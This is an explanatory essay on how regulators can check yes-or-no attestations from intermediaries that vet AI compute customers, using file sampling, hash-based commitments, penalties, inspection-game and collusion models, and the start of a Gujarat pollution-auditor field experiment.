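# How regulators can check compliance attestations without seeing the underlying data

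## The problem of checking a yes-or-no attestation

A compliance attestation is a signed statement that someone has met a rule, submitted without the supporting evidence. Regulators rely on such statements in many fields. An auditor signs that a company's accounts are fair, a laboratory that a factory's smoke stays under the limit, and a surveyor that a ship is fit for sea. The official who receives the signature usually doesn't look at the ledgers, the readings or the hull. This saves a lot of work and goes well as long as the signer actually did the checking. Verifying that is an old problem in regulation, and it gets harder when the official has agreed in advance not to see the evidence.

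That harder version could soon arise with computing power. Training and running the most capable AI systems takes data centers with tens of thousands of specialized chips, and developers often rent that capacity instead of building it. Governments have started to care who rents it. A November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that runs US export controls, ties exports of advanced chips to who a data center's customers are and where their parent companies are based, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Someone has to vet those customers, though it doesn't have to be the government.

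### From the customer to the regulator

The chain starts with the compute customer, a person or company that rents computing power. The customer holds its code and training data and knows what the work is for.

The provider, meaning the cloud or data-center operator, comes next. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) reviews the privacy policies of large and small providers to see what they collect. Providers have their customers' names, billing addresses, card details and IP addresses. They know which hardware each customer ordered and for how many hours, and they can see the power draw and network traffic of their clusters. By design, they typically cannot inspect the customer's code or data. Customers can fake much of the identity information, but they would find the billing records very hard or impossible to alter.

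The intermediary is the private body that vets compute customers. It examines the underlying data, which consists of their identity, ownership, billing and usage records, and gives the regulator only a list of customers with "yes" or "no" beside each. Heim and colleagues assign this job to the compute provider, though an outside firm could also do it.

The usual reason for a government to accept a yes-or-no attestation without seeing the underlying data is privacy. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (2026) warns that automating compliance on a large scale without strong privacy protection creates new surveillance, concentrations of data and targets for hackers. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, has called customer screening by cloud providers incompatible with privacy rules. The privacy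 objection is stronger when oversight moves from training a model to using one because, as *Beyond Training* (2026) points out, monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not. Another reason is to protect trade secrets, since a rival would learn a good deal from knowing when a developer began a large training run and how many chips it used.

Foreign customers also worry that a file opened for safety reasons will end up with an intelligence service. Heim and colleagues point out that in 2022 the US government used its foreign-surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts, and that the European Court of Justice has twice struck down agreements for sending Europeans' data to the United States. Customers who know this history may rent elsewhere.

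BIS also has too few staff to read every customer's file, even if it had all the files. It has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia and makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year, according to Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*.

Early proposals already tended to limit what providers would report to regulators. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, wanted providers to keep records and report only the customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. Heim and colleagues suggested that providers report only on reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. A yes-or-no attestation discloses even less. Even if every answer is honest, a regulator cannot combine answers from different providers to measure a customer's total usage. *Hardware-Level Governance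 of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a customer whom one provider turns away can split its work among several others, and a regulator with no usage figures cannot reconstruct the full workload.

### Ten thousand customers

Suppose an intermediary has 10,000 customers and should refuse 100 of them, perhaps because they are fronts for sanctioned companies or lied about their owners. If the intermediary is careful and catches all 100, the regulator receives a yes for 9,900 customers, or 99%. If it is careless and approves everyone, the regulator receives a yes for all 10,000.

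The share of yes answers therefore differs by only one percentage point between the best possible intermediary and one that does nothing. The regulator can interpret even that gap only if it already knows that 100 customers deserved a no, which is what it hired the intermediary to find out. A careful intermediary whose customers were all honest would also answer yes 100% of the time.

Worse, the intermediary can choose the number. A false pass is a "yes" for a customer whom the intermediary should have refused or referred to the regulator. A lax intermediary gives false passes through carelessness, so they lie scattered over many files. A corrupt one gives them on purpose, often to a few chosen customers. Here are five intermediaries with the same 10,000 customers:

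| Intermediary | Bad customers refused | Good customers refused | "Yes" answers | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 100 | 0 | 99% | 0 |
| Lax, approves everyone | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100 |
| Lax, errs in both directions | 50 | 50 | 99% | 50 |
| Corrupt, sells five passes | 95 | 5 | 99% | 5 |
| Corrupt, refuses harmless customers for show | 0 | 100 | 99% | 100 |

Four of the five report the same figure. The last one can report 99% without losing any business by making up 100 applicants, refusing them, and approving all 10,000 real ones.

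Epidemiologists know this problem well, because they often have to estimate how common a disease is with a test of unknown accuracy. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, set out the formula. Rewritten for customers, it is

R = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

where R is the share of customers the intermediary refuses, π is the share it ought to refuse, Se is the share of bad customers it does refuse, and Sp is the share of good customers it passes. The careful intermediary has π = 0.01 and Se = Sp = 1, so R is 0.01. The one that refuses 100 harmless customers for show has Se = 0 and refuses 100 of 9,900 good ones, and R is again 0.01. The regulator observes R and nothing else, which leaves three unknowns and one number. More customers don't help. They only pin down R more exactly.

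Honest errors make attestations even harder to check. Lewis and Torgerson cite a blood test for tuberculosis in cattle that detects 90.9% of infected animals and clears 96.5% of healthy ones. An intermediary with that accuracy would refuse about 91 of the 100 bad customers, along with nearly 350 good ones, and would answer "yes" for about 95.6% of all customers. To a regulator expecting 99%, it would look worse than a dishonest intermediary that made up the expected figure.

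A regulator cannot identify a bad intermediary from its yes-or-no answers alone. Attaching customers' names to the answers helps a little, because the regulator can compare the approved customers with lists it already holds, but the useful information then comes from the lists. Either way, the regulator needs some information from outside the intermediary.

### Where an independent signal can come from

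The most direct source of evidence is a sample of files. After the answers are in, the regulator or someone working for it picks some customers and opens the records behind them. This requires someone to see real data, though only for the customers in the sample. It also works better against carelessness than against corruption. On average, a hundred random files will contain one false pass from the intermediary that approves everyone, but only 0.05 from the intermediary that sold five false passes.

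A regulator could instead have a second intermediary vet the same customer without knowing the first answer, then compare the two verdicts. This seems less intrusive because the regulator sees no records, but the second intermediary does, so one more private firm holds the data. Lewis and Torgerson show why extra checks can help: three independent tests on one population yield seven separate counts for seven unknowns, and two tests on two populations with different disease rates yield six counts for six unknowns. But this depends on the tests being independent. If two intermediaries rely on the same forged ownership certificate, they make the same mistake, and their agreement is very weak evidence that they are right.

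Unlike a blood test, an intermediary may also have a stake in the result. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) studies schemes that reward people when their reports predict other people's, for cases where nobody can observe the truth. Telling the truth is one stable outcome of such a scheme, but there are many others, and some pay as well or better. For two intermediaries, the obvious candidate is to say yes every time. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, compared a large set of these schemes with a simpler one, in which a trusted evaluator checks some reports. The simpler scheme pays people for agreeing with the evaluator on those reports and pays them unconditionally for the rest. It gave stronger guarantees of honest reporting while using the evaluator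 less. The result is theoretical, and one of the paper's examples is students grading each other's work. Students aren't paid by the people they grade, whereas an intermediary might be. Still, the result is a reason to prefer checking a few files to paying for a second opinion on all of them.

A planted customer is a fictitious applicant whom the regulator sends to test an intermediary's vetting. The regulator doesn't need to see any real customer's data, because it wrote the applicant's file itself. But a planted customer only tests how the intermediary treats strangers. An intermediary that sells approvals to a few trusted friends could refuse every planted customer and score very well on the test.

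The last source is an outside event such as a prosecution, a leak or a tip from an employee. The regulator needs no access beforehand, though the person with the tip has usually seen something, and the investigation that follows will need records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a case in which even a physical inspection may have failed. In 2026, US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, alleging that the conspirators shipped servers to China and set out non-working replicas with serial-number stickers for the inspectors to find. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. Events like this can expose a check that seemed sound, but regulators can't control when they happen.

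### Procedures, files and re-performance

"We inspect the intermediary" can mean several different things. Suppose the intermediary has said yes, and one of the 10,000 customers is a trading company whose real owner is under sanctions and does not appear in the company's papers.

An inspector can review procedures without opening any customer's file. The review covers the intermediary's manual, staffing and screening software, and how often it updates its sanctions lists. The inspector would notice if the intermediary had no system, but not if it ignored a good one, and would learn nothing about the trading company.

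An inspector who reviews the trading company's file to see whether it supports the "yes" finds a registry extract, a declaration of ownership and a clean screening result, all signed and dated. A file review would catch an intermediary that never did the work, but here the intermediary did the work and the declaration is still false. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024), an article on export-control audits, points out that people planning to evade the rules will not admit it on an end-use certificate or letter of assurance, so an auditor has to corroborate these documents with other sources.

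Re-performance means repeating the check from the original records and comparing the result with the one reported. The inspector gets the company's entry straight from the registry, traces who owns the listed owner, screens those names, and compares the billing and usage records with the business the company claims to be in. This is the method with a real chance of catching a false yes. It also costs the most and exposes the most data, and it can fail if the registry is corrupt or badly kept.

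Many current proposals call for checking only documents. Avellar and Grunewald, for example, would have accredited auditors review the documents that show whether an exporter vetted its customers. They concede that most of their mechanisms rely partly on material that the exporter or chip owner could falsify.

Cryptographic proofs have the same limit. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true while revealing nothing else, and *Unsnarling the Red Tape* proposes using such proofs to show compliance with minimal disclosure. An intermediary might use one to prove that it checked every customer in its records against the sanctions list. Unlike a signature alone, the proof would rule out the possibility that the intermediary skipped the check. But the hidden owner would still go undetected, because the proof covers only the names in the records and his is not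 there.

### Who has to look

Some people think conclusions are enough if the government supervises the intermediary well. Onni Aarne and Erich Grunewald's proposal for private export auditors is probably the best version of this view. BIS would accredit the auditors, approve their audit plans and penalize those who failed to carry them out, and the auditors would report any evidence of a violation. In his summary, Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month per million AI chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, for about $2.5 million a year. BIS would need a team of 6 to 14 people. Those estimates are for chips, which an auditor can visit and count. Hidden owners are harder to find, but the general argument still applies. Without a private intermediary, there would realistically be very little vetting by anyone, and a firm that could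 lose its accreditation has a reason to do the job well.

The opposite view is that a regulator that cannot open files has given up its job. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, separate setting rules, enforcing them and verifying compliance, and argue that enforcement without verification invites covert evasion. Verification, for them, includes audits and reviews of computing logs. Heim and colleagues, who favor intermediaries, partly agree. They want spot checks on the providers, and say direct inspection by the regulator may be necessary where the provider and the AI developer are the same firm or close partners, because both profit from fast progress and so have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports. To punish a false attestation, an agency also needs evidence that will stand up on appeal, which a list of yes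 answers does not provide.

However, regulators with the right to inspect files do not necessarily inspect them. BIS already has the authority to review export documents, but Avellar and Grunewald say it is unclear how systematically it does so. *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (Salehi, 2026) discusses a Commerce Department audit which found that officials were not consistently verifying where controlled exports to China end up.

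Much of the dispute depends on what "well supervised" means. A supervisor who only approves audit plans and counts yeses is in the same position as the regulator with 10,000 answers, and could not tell if an auditor stopped following its plan. Opening even fifty files of its own choosing would give the supervisor evidence beyond the auditors' conclusions. If no outsider may ever see a real customer's records, the supervisor can check auditors only by using planted customers and whatever outside events reveal.

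## Theory: what samples and penalties can achieve

A regulator with the right to open some of the intermediary's files must decide how many to open, how to pick them, and how hard to punish an intermediary whose files fail inspection. Game theorists have worked on these questions since the early 1960s, first for arms control treaties and later for taxes, accounting, pollution and train tickets. Most of their arithmetic applies unchanged to compute customers. The difficulties come from its assumptions, especially that an inspector who opens a file can tell whether the "yes" was right.

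### How many files to open

Let p be the share of approved files that are false passes. A file drawn at random is sound with probability 1 − p, and n files drawn independently are all sound with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the sample contains at least one false pass is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

One of the intermediaries in the earlier example approved all 10,000 of its customers, including 100 it should have refused, so p is 0.01. If an inspector opens 300 of its files at random, the chance that all are sound is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The inspector therefore has about a 95% chance of drawing at least one false pass, and will draw three on average.

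The formula assumes that the inspector puts each file back before drawing the next. Nobody would do that, and as the inspector works through sound files, the false passes make up a growing share of what is left. For N files, K of them false passes, the exact chance is

1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b files out of a. The fraction is the number of samples that miss every false pass, divided by the number of all possible samples. There is an easy approximation when K is small. Each false pass has a chance of n/N of landing in the sample, so it escapes with probability 1 − n/N, and all K of them escape with probability of about (1 − n/N)^K.

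The correction barely changes the required sample size when there are 100 false passes, but it matters a lot when there is only one. A sample of n files out of N includes a single false pass with probability exactly n/N, so a 95% chance of finding it requires checking 9,500 of the 10,000 files. The uncorrected formula gives about 30,000, three times the number of files that exist.

| False passes among 10,000 files | Chance that 300 random files include one | Files needed for a 95% chance |
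|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | about 300 |
| 50 | 78% | about 580 |
| 10 | 26% | about 2,600 |
| 5 | 14% | about 4,500 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

So a modest sample will usually expose a lax intermediary but miss a corrupt one that sold a few passes. To have a good chance of catching the intermediary that sold five passes, the inspector would need to read nearly half of all customers' records, which is roughly what the yes-or-no system was meant to avoid.

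A clean sample is also weaker evidence than it looks. If an inspector opens 300 files from a set of 10,000 and finds nothing wrong, the regulator can be 95% confident that the set contains fewer than about 100 false passes, but it has learned very little about whether there are five. The usual shortcut for calculating this limit is to divide three by the sample size, which gives 1% of the set.

Repeated sampling helps somewhat. If the regulator draws a fresh 300 files every quarter for three years, and the five bought customers remain customers throughout, the chance of drawing at least one of them rises from 14% to about 84%. For a single bought customer, it rises from 3% to about 31%. But a front company that needs only one large training run may be gone within three months, before the next sample is drawn.

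### Inspectors make mistakes too

The calculations so far assume that inspectors recognize every false pass whose file they open, but real inspectors miss some. If s is the share they recognize, s × p replaces p in the formula. With a sample of 300 files, an inspector who recognizes half of the false passes has a 78% chance of catching the intermediary that approved everyone. The inspector would need roughly twice as many files, about 600, to get back to 95%.

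For some false passes, such as the trading company with the hidden owner, s is zero if the inspector only reads the file, so even reading all 10,000 files wouldn't catch them.

This affects how a regulator should spend a fixed budget. Suppose that re-performing a check costs five times as much as reading a file, but recognizes 90% of false passes where reading recognizes 10%. With 100 false passes among 10,000 files, a regulator that reads 300 files has a 26% chance of catching at least one. If it re-performs 60 checks for the same money, the chance is 42%, and it looks into the affairs of 240 fewer customers. These percentages are made up, and reading would be the better choice if it worked nearly as well as re-performance. Regulators can easily end up counting the files they open, because that number is simple to report, and overlooking s, the share of false passes that a check recognizes.

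Inspectors can also fault a sound file by mistake. If they do this with one in a hundred sound files, a perfectly careful intermediary will seem to have about three false passes in a sample of 300. A perfect inspector would expect to find the same number at the intermediary that approved everyone. The obvious remedy is to have a second inspector review every faulted file, and to let the intermediary explain, before counting it as a false pass. This adds little work, since there are only a handful of such files.

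### Random and risk-based selection

A sensible regulator will first check customers who seem suspicious, such as companies registered a few months ago or companies ordering far more computing power than their stated business could use. This approach, called risk-based selection, finds more violations than choosing customers at random.

If 500 of the 10,000 files carry such warning signs, and 60 of the 100 false passes are among them, an inspector who opens 150 of the suspicious files will find about 18 false passes. An inspector who opens 150 files drawn at random from all 10,000 will find one or two on average, and has a 22% chance of finding none.

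Only the random batch gives an estimate of the intermediary's overall failure rate that is correct on average, because every file had the same chance of being in it. The actual number of false passes is 100. Applying the suspicious files' 12% failure rate to all customers would give 1,200, and pooling both batches gives a rate of 6.5%, or 650 false passes. With 150 files the random batch's estimate is very rough, so a regulator that cares about the overall rate needs a larger random batch. It can still use the targeted files by applying the 12% to the 500 suspicious customers only, but it has to estimate the rate for the other 9,500 from a random draw among them.

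Random selection can also catch customers who show no warning signs, which targeting would miss. A corrupt intermediary that knows the signs will sell its passes to customers who don't show any, or tidy up the files of those who do. The regulator can reduce this problem by targeting what is hard to disguise. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, notes that when inspectors divide a population into groups, they should put the most effort where cheating is most profitable, and that cheating concentrates there as well. For compute customers, this suggests weighting the sample by the size of the bill, since a large order is worth more to a sanctioned buyer than a small one, and Heim and colleagues found that billing records are among the hardest for a customer to fake. Small customers should still have some chance of inspection, because otherwise a large buyer could avoid it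 by splitting its order.

### Fixing the records before the draw

Everything so far depends on the files being the same ones the intermediary used when it made its attestations. If an inspector sends a list of 300 names on Monday and arrives on Thursday, an intermediary that never checked anyone has three days to run 300 checks and backdate them, and it will pass.

Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, warned that a country might tamper with the whole set of items before the inspector draws from it, to lower the chance of detection. An intermediary could do this by deleting the files of customers it had falsely passed, or by adding harmless files. Suppose 100 of its 10,000 files are false passes. If it adds another 10,000 files for customers who don't exist, the chance that a random sample of 300 includes at least one false pass drops from 95% to 78%.

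The regulator therefore needs the intermediary to commit to its complete set of records before the intermediary knows which ones the inspector will open. Handing over a copy would achieve this but would also reveal everyone's data. The intermediary can instead use cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and in practice nobody can find a different file that gives it or work out the file's contents from it.

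The intermediary hashes every customer's file, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until one hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree. As transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains, changing any record changes its hash and every hash above it. So the intermediary gives the regulator only the top hash and the number of files, and the regulator then draws its sample. For each file drawn, the intermediary produces the file and the neighboring hashes along the path to the top, about 14 of them for a set of 10,000. The inspector recalculates the top hash and compares it with the one on record. If they match, the file is the one the intermediary committed to.

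The regulator learns nothing about the other 9,700 files, as long as the intermediary mixes a secret random number into each file before hashing it. Without that number, if a file contained only a company's name, someone could hash a list of likely names and look for a match.

Customers come and go, so a single top hash isn't enough. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* describes a log designed for a keeper nobody trusts. The keeper must be able to prove that any given entry is still there and that the current log is consistent with every earlier version an auditor saw. An intermediary could submit a new top hash every night, and the regulator could check that each night's log extended the previous one without rewriting it. The computing load is no obstacle, since the design handled more than 1,750 new entries and 8,000 audits a second in Crosby and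 Wallach's tests.

Such a log only shows that nobody changed an entry afterwards. If the ownership declaration was false when the intermediary logged it, the log will preserve the false declaration. Crosby and Wallach make the same distinction about the keeper of the log, since only entries made before the keeper turns dishonest are safe. The log also can't reveal a customer whom the intermediary never entered. To catch that, the regulator would need a total from elsewhere, such as the number of accounts the cloud provider bills, which is harder to get if the provider is itself the intermediary.

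Requiring an intermediary to commit to its files before the sample is drawn again helps mostly to catch laxity. A careless intermediary would have to fake 10,000 checks instead of 300, so it may as well do them. But a corrupt one knows which five files it needs to falsify and can do so before it calculates the first hash.

### How large the penalty has to be

Inspectors don't need to catch every false pass if the fear of being caught is enough. For an intermediary that only weighs up money, the condition is

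q × F > G

where q is the chance of detection, F the penalty and G the gain from cheating.

Suppose a front company offers an intermediary a $1 million bribe for one false pass. The regulator opens 3% of files at random and its inspectors always recognize a false pass, so q is 0.03. To deter the intermediary, the penalty has to exceed $1 million ÷ 0.03, or about $33 million. If the intermediary also has to give back the bribe when caught, the threshold drops to $32.3 million. If the intermediary keeps the bribe but inspectors recognize only half of the false passes they open, the threshold rises to $67 million. If the government then wins only half of its cases in court, it rises to $133 million.

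If the penalty is the same for any number of false passes, an intermediary that has sold one has less reason to refuse the next. Selling five at $1 million each brings in $5 million with a 14% risk of being caught, so a penalty of about $35 million would deter it. Selling 100 brings in $100 million with a 95% risk, so the flat penalty would have to be about $105 million. A fine of about $33 million for each false pass the regulator finds would be enough, however many the intermediary sells.

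A much smaller penalty is enough to deter laxity. Suppose a proper check costs $200. An intermediary that skips the checks on all 10,000 customers saves $2 million. If 100 of those customers are bad, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of exposing the intermediary, so a penalty of $2.1 million makes skipping the checks unprofitable on average.

But honest intermediaries also make mistakes. One that did all its checks and still let five bad customers through has a 14% chance of failing the same sample, and it would be harsh to fine it as though it had done no checks. The regulator could instead act only when a sample contains at least two false passes. This would lower the chance of catching the intermediary that approved everyone from 95% to about 80%, and the chance of catching the honest one with five mistakes from 14% to less than 1%. But the intermediary that sold five passes would also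 escape detection more than 99% of the time, because counting false passes can't distinguish bribes from mistakes. A regulator that wants to catch bribery has to investigate how each false pass happened, even if there is only one.

The deterrent effect of a penalty also depends on how much the intermediary can pay. A firm with $5 million in assets can't lose more than $5 million, whatever the official penalty. To deter it from taking a $1 million bribe, the chance of detection would have to be over 20%, which means opening more than 2,000 of the 10,000 files. Raising the official penalty from $33 million to $100 million would not deter this firm any further.

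The regulator could require every intermediary to post a bond large enough to cover the penalty, but few firms could afford one, and the market would shrink to those few. Insurance spreads the cost but weakens the threat, unless the insurer also inspects the intermediaries. Losing accreditation may be the most practical threat. A firm that expects to earn $4 million a year from vetting for another ten years stands to lose about $40 million before discounting, while one that plans to close next year stands to lose only $4 million. The penalty can also fall on people instead of the firm. *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) points out that non-monetary punishments, from loss of face to prison, can work even when a monitor's ability to pay is limited.

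### Inspection games

The deterrence condition treats the chance of inspection as fixed, but the regulator chooses it, partly according to what it expects the intermediary to do. The intermediary, in turn, is guessing how often the regulator will inspect. Game theorists call this an inspection game. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field and treats the basic problem as a statistical test in which the inspected party can manipulate the data.

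Avenhaus works through a simple case from the Munich transport system, in which a passenger decides whether to buy a ticket and the operator decides whether to check. Suppose, for illustration, that the fare is €3, the fine is €60 and each check costs €1.50. If the operator never checked, nobody would pay, and it would have reason to start checking. If it checked everyone, everyone would pay, the inspectors would collect no fines, and an operator watching its costs would cut back on checks.

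The stable outcome lies in between. The operator checks a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine, here 5%, so a passenger without a ticket expects to lose €3, the price of a ticket. The share of passengers who ride without paying equals the cost of a check divided by the fine, here 2.5%, so the fines just cover the cost of the checks. Replacing the fare with the $1 million bribe and the fine with the $33 million penalty in the first ratio gives the 3% inspection rate again.

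Avenhaus reports that the actual rate of checks in Munich was close to the predicted rate. But the city treasurer complained in 1997 that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. One reason Avenhaus gives is that habitual fare dodgers recognize the inspectors before the checks begin. An intermediary has the same advantage if it deals with the same three officials every year and hears from the hotel when they book.

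Some cheating always remains in this game, and that should bother a regulator most. If every intermediary complied, inspections would find nothing, and someone would cut the inspection budget. The inspector can solve this by announcing a strategy and binding itself to it before the other side decides how to behave, which Avenhaus and colleagues call leadership. A regulator could do this by writing the 3% rate into a regulation and funding it for several years. It should publish the rate but keep the choice of files secret.

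Commitment matters even more when inspectors raise false alarms. In Avenhaus's arms control version of the game, a state that complies still loses something if the inspector wrongly accuses it, so false alarms reduce the advantage of complying, and the inspector loses from them too. If the inspector is free to skip inspections, full compliance is no longer a stable outcome. Avenhaus shows that it becomes one again if the inspector always inspects and credibly announces how strict its test will be. A stricter test catches more violations but raises more false alarms, so the inspector's best choice is the least strict test at which the state prefers to comply. A regulator may therefore have to accept some wrong accusations to get compliance, which is another reason to review every faulted file a second time before imposing a penalty.

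Dresher studied an inspector who has to spread a fixed number of inspections over a larger number of periods, and von Stengel (2014) generalized the problem. If the inspector commits to a random schedule, the other side behaves legally, but only while inspections remain. A regulator that can afford four visits a year and makes the fourth in August has nothing to deter the intermediary for the rest of the year. It would do better to decide each month by lottery whether to visit, and accept that some years will cost more than others.

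Avenhaus also considers a yearly inspection that is certain to find any violation, with quicker, less reliable checks in between. The cheater gains more the longer the violation goes undetected. If the penalty is larger than a whole year's gain, the annual inspection is enough to deter cheating, and the interim checks only add false alarms. This analysis fits compute customers less well than nuclear plants, because a plant is still there at the end of the year, while a customer may have finished its training run and left with the model. Penalizing the intermediary later doesn't recover the model, so early checks on large orders are worth some false alarms.

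### When the intermediary and the customer collude

Inspection games usually have two players, but when a government relies on an intermediary there are three, and two of them may collude. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, set out this problem with a principal (here, the regulator) who wants information, a supervisor (the intermediary) who obtains it, and an agent (the compute customer) whom the supervisor watches.

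In Tirole's example, the agent makes parts, some of them faulty. The supervisor inspects a sample and reports how many were faulty. The principal can't judge the quality and sees only that the parts arrived. If nobody can pay anyone secretly, the principal can pay the supervisor a flat wage. The supervisor then has no reason to lie, and the principal learns everything the supervisor knows. With secret payments, the agent and supervisor do best by underreporting the faults and splitting the proceeds, so the principal learns nothing and would be better off not hiring the supervisor.

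Tirole is clear that this result is extreme and depends on the principal having no information of its own. If the principal can observe even a noisy outcome related to quality, it can tie the supervisor's pay to that outcome and make honest supervision worthwhile again. For a regulator that receives only "yes" answers, the outcome would have to come from a file sample or one of the other outside signals. Tirole also argues that long relationships make collusion easier to sustain, which would explain why organizations use outside consultants and move civil servants around. Rotating intermediaries among customers would follow the same logic, but it would show each customer's records to more firms. Tirole expects most secret payments to take forms other than cash, and for an intermediary the most likely form is probably repeat business.

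The direct remedy is to outbid the bribe. *A Three-Tier Agency Model with Collusive Auditing* (Suzuki, 2011) gives a simple version of the condition. If the customer would pay up to U to avoid a bad report, and keeping the bribe secret wastes part of it so that the intermediary benefits from only a fraction k, the regulator must offer at least k × U for an honest report. With U at $1 million and k at 0.6, the regulator must offer at least $600,000 for every bad customer the intermediary refuses. This reward also gives the intermediary a reason to invent bad customers. Suzuki rules this out by assuming that nobody can fake the proof, but a regulator that sees only a "no" can't assume that.

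Heavier penalties on customers can backfire. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) shows that a manager who faces a larger punishment will offer the auditor a larger bribe to avoid it. Similarly, a customer who would be fined $10 million if the intermediary reported it would pay nearly that much for silence. At the 3% inspection rate used earlier, the penalty on the intermediary would have to exceed $300 million to offset that bribe. In the paper's model, the best contract stops short of maximum deterrence, even when punishments have no upper limit.

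Kofman and Lawarrée's recommendation about a second auditor depends on who is available. In their 1993 model, internal auditors cost nothing but may collude, while external auditors cost money but never collude. They show that the best arrangement may be to use the internal auditor and send the external one at random. This is close to a private intermediary plus a small government sample, and it's probably the best theoretical case for that design. The case depends on the model's assumption that the external auditor can't be bought.

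The principal also has to carry out the audits it promises. Khalil and Lawarrée (2006) study what happens when it can't commit to auditing. An auditor who is easy to compromise may then be completely useless, and even very stiff sanctions for fraud won't make the audits worth paying for. They conclude that independent external auditors are needed. The regulation that fixes the inspection rate in advance therefore matters in both kinds of model.

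Kofman and Lawarrée (1996) drop the incorruptible auditor and ask whether two corruptible ones can police each other. Both examine the same agent and report at the same time. If the reports differ, the auditor who told the truth can prove it and is rewarded, and the liar is punished. The agent can't pay more in bribes than the lie is worth. If the lie is worth $1 million, each auditor gets at most $500,000, so a reward and a punishment each a little above $500,000 will make both tell the truth. Both amounts are far below the earlier $33 million because one auditor's lie is now certain to come out if the other is honest.

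The drawback is that someone has to check every customer twice. Sending a follow-up auditor only some of the time, and raising the punishment to compensate, does not work. If auditors never know whether they are the original or the follow-up, there is a stable outcome in which they all take the bribe. Nobody exposes anyone, so nobody is punished, however large the punishment would be. If follow-up auditors always know their role, the agent can bribe the original auditor for almost nothing and save its money for a bribe that the follow-up auditor will also accept.

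Regulators can prevent bribery by telling follow-up auditors their role only some of the time, and never letting the agent know which ones have been told. A follow-up auditor who knows that another auditor has already approved the agent also knows that a reward is available, and will want a bribe at least as large. The agent can't tell which auditors need the larger bribe and can't afford to offer it to all of them. By Kofman and Lawarrée's formulas, a reward of $900,000 and a punishment a little above $2.1 million rule out the bribe if the lie is worth $1 million, follow-ups happen half the time, and half of the follow-up auditors know their role. If follow-ups happen only 3% of the time, the reward has to be above $985,000 and the punishment about $65 million.

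These models leave out a lot. The auditors in the 1996 model learn the truth without error or effort, so they can be corrupt but not lax. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add a supervisor who takes money to stop looking and so has no guilty knowledge to uncover. They find that the principal can ignore this danger if supervision is likely to turn up information cheaply. Kessler (2004), in *Optimal Auditing in Hierarchical Relationships*, shows that auditing more often gains the principal nothing if a bribed auditor can hide evidence but not fabricate it. Frequency starts to matter once someone can falsify the evidence. Ownership papers are easy to falsify, so frequency probably matters when auditing compute customers. David Rahman has modeled a different remedy, in which the principal secretly tests the monitor.

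Stopping every bribe may not be worthwhile. In *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (1996), Kofman and Lawarrée consider auditors who may be honest or dishonest, when the principal can't tell which. A reward large enough to keep the dishonest ones from taking bribes also goes to the honest ones, who would have told the truth anyway, so tolerating a little collusion is sometimes cheaper. That conclusion makes sense for a company losing some profit, but it's harder to accept if the one bribed approval goes to a weapons program.

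Kofman and Lawarrée thought their two-auditor scheme would suit organizations that can't let outsiders in. Their example was the US tax agency, whose staff may not release tax returns outside the Treasury Department, so outside auditors could hardly investigate suspected bribery there. A government that promised compute customers similar secrecy could have its accredited intermediaries recheck samples of one another's files, and no official would need to see a record. But the scheme works only if the two auditors can't talk to each other, and collusion becomes more likely when the same auditors meet repeatedly. Kofman and Lawarrée consider it reasonable to assume that the auditors can't talk if the principal has a very large pool of them to draw from, but a country with three accredited intermediaries doesn't have such a pool.

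## A field experiment: repeat checks on pollution auditors in Gujarat

The models above assume that auditors weigh what they gain from a false report against the risk of being caught. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomized experiment that tested this on working auditors in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors at about half of the factories in the study and kept the existing arrangements at the rest.

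### Plants that chose their own auditors

Since 1996, a court order has required Gujarati plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Private firms audited the plants in this study. The auditor visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution from its boiler stack and drain, and sent the readings to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which oversees about 20,000 plants.

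The rules were strict. Auditors needed technical degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the board could decertify anyone who filed false readings. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and hardly anyone checked the work. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. The board thought them useless for enforcement, so it reviewed them only as a formality.

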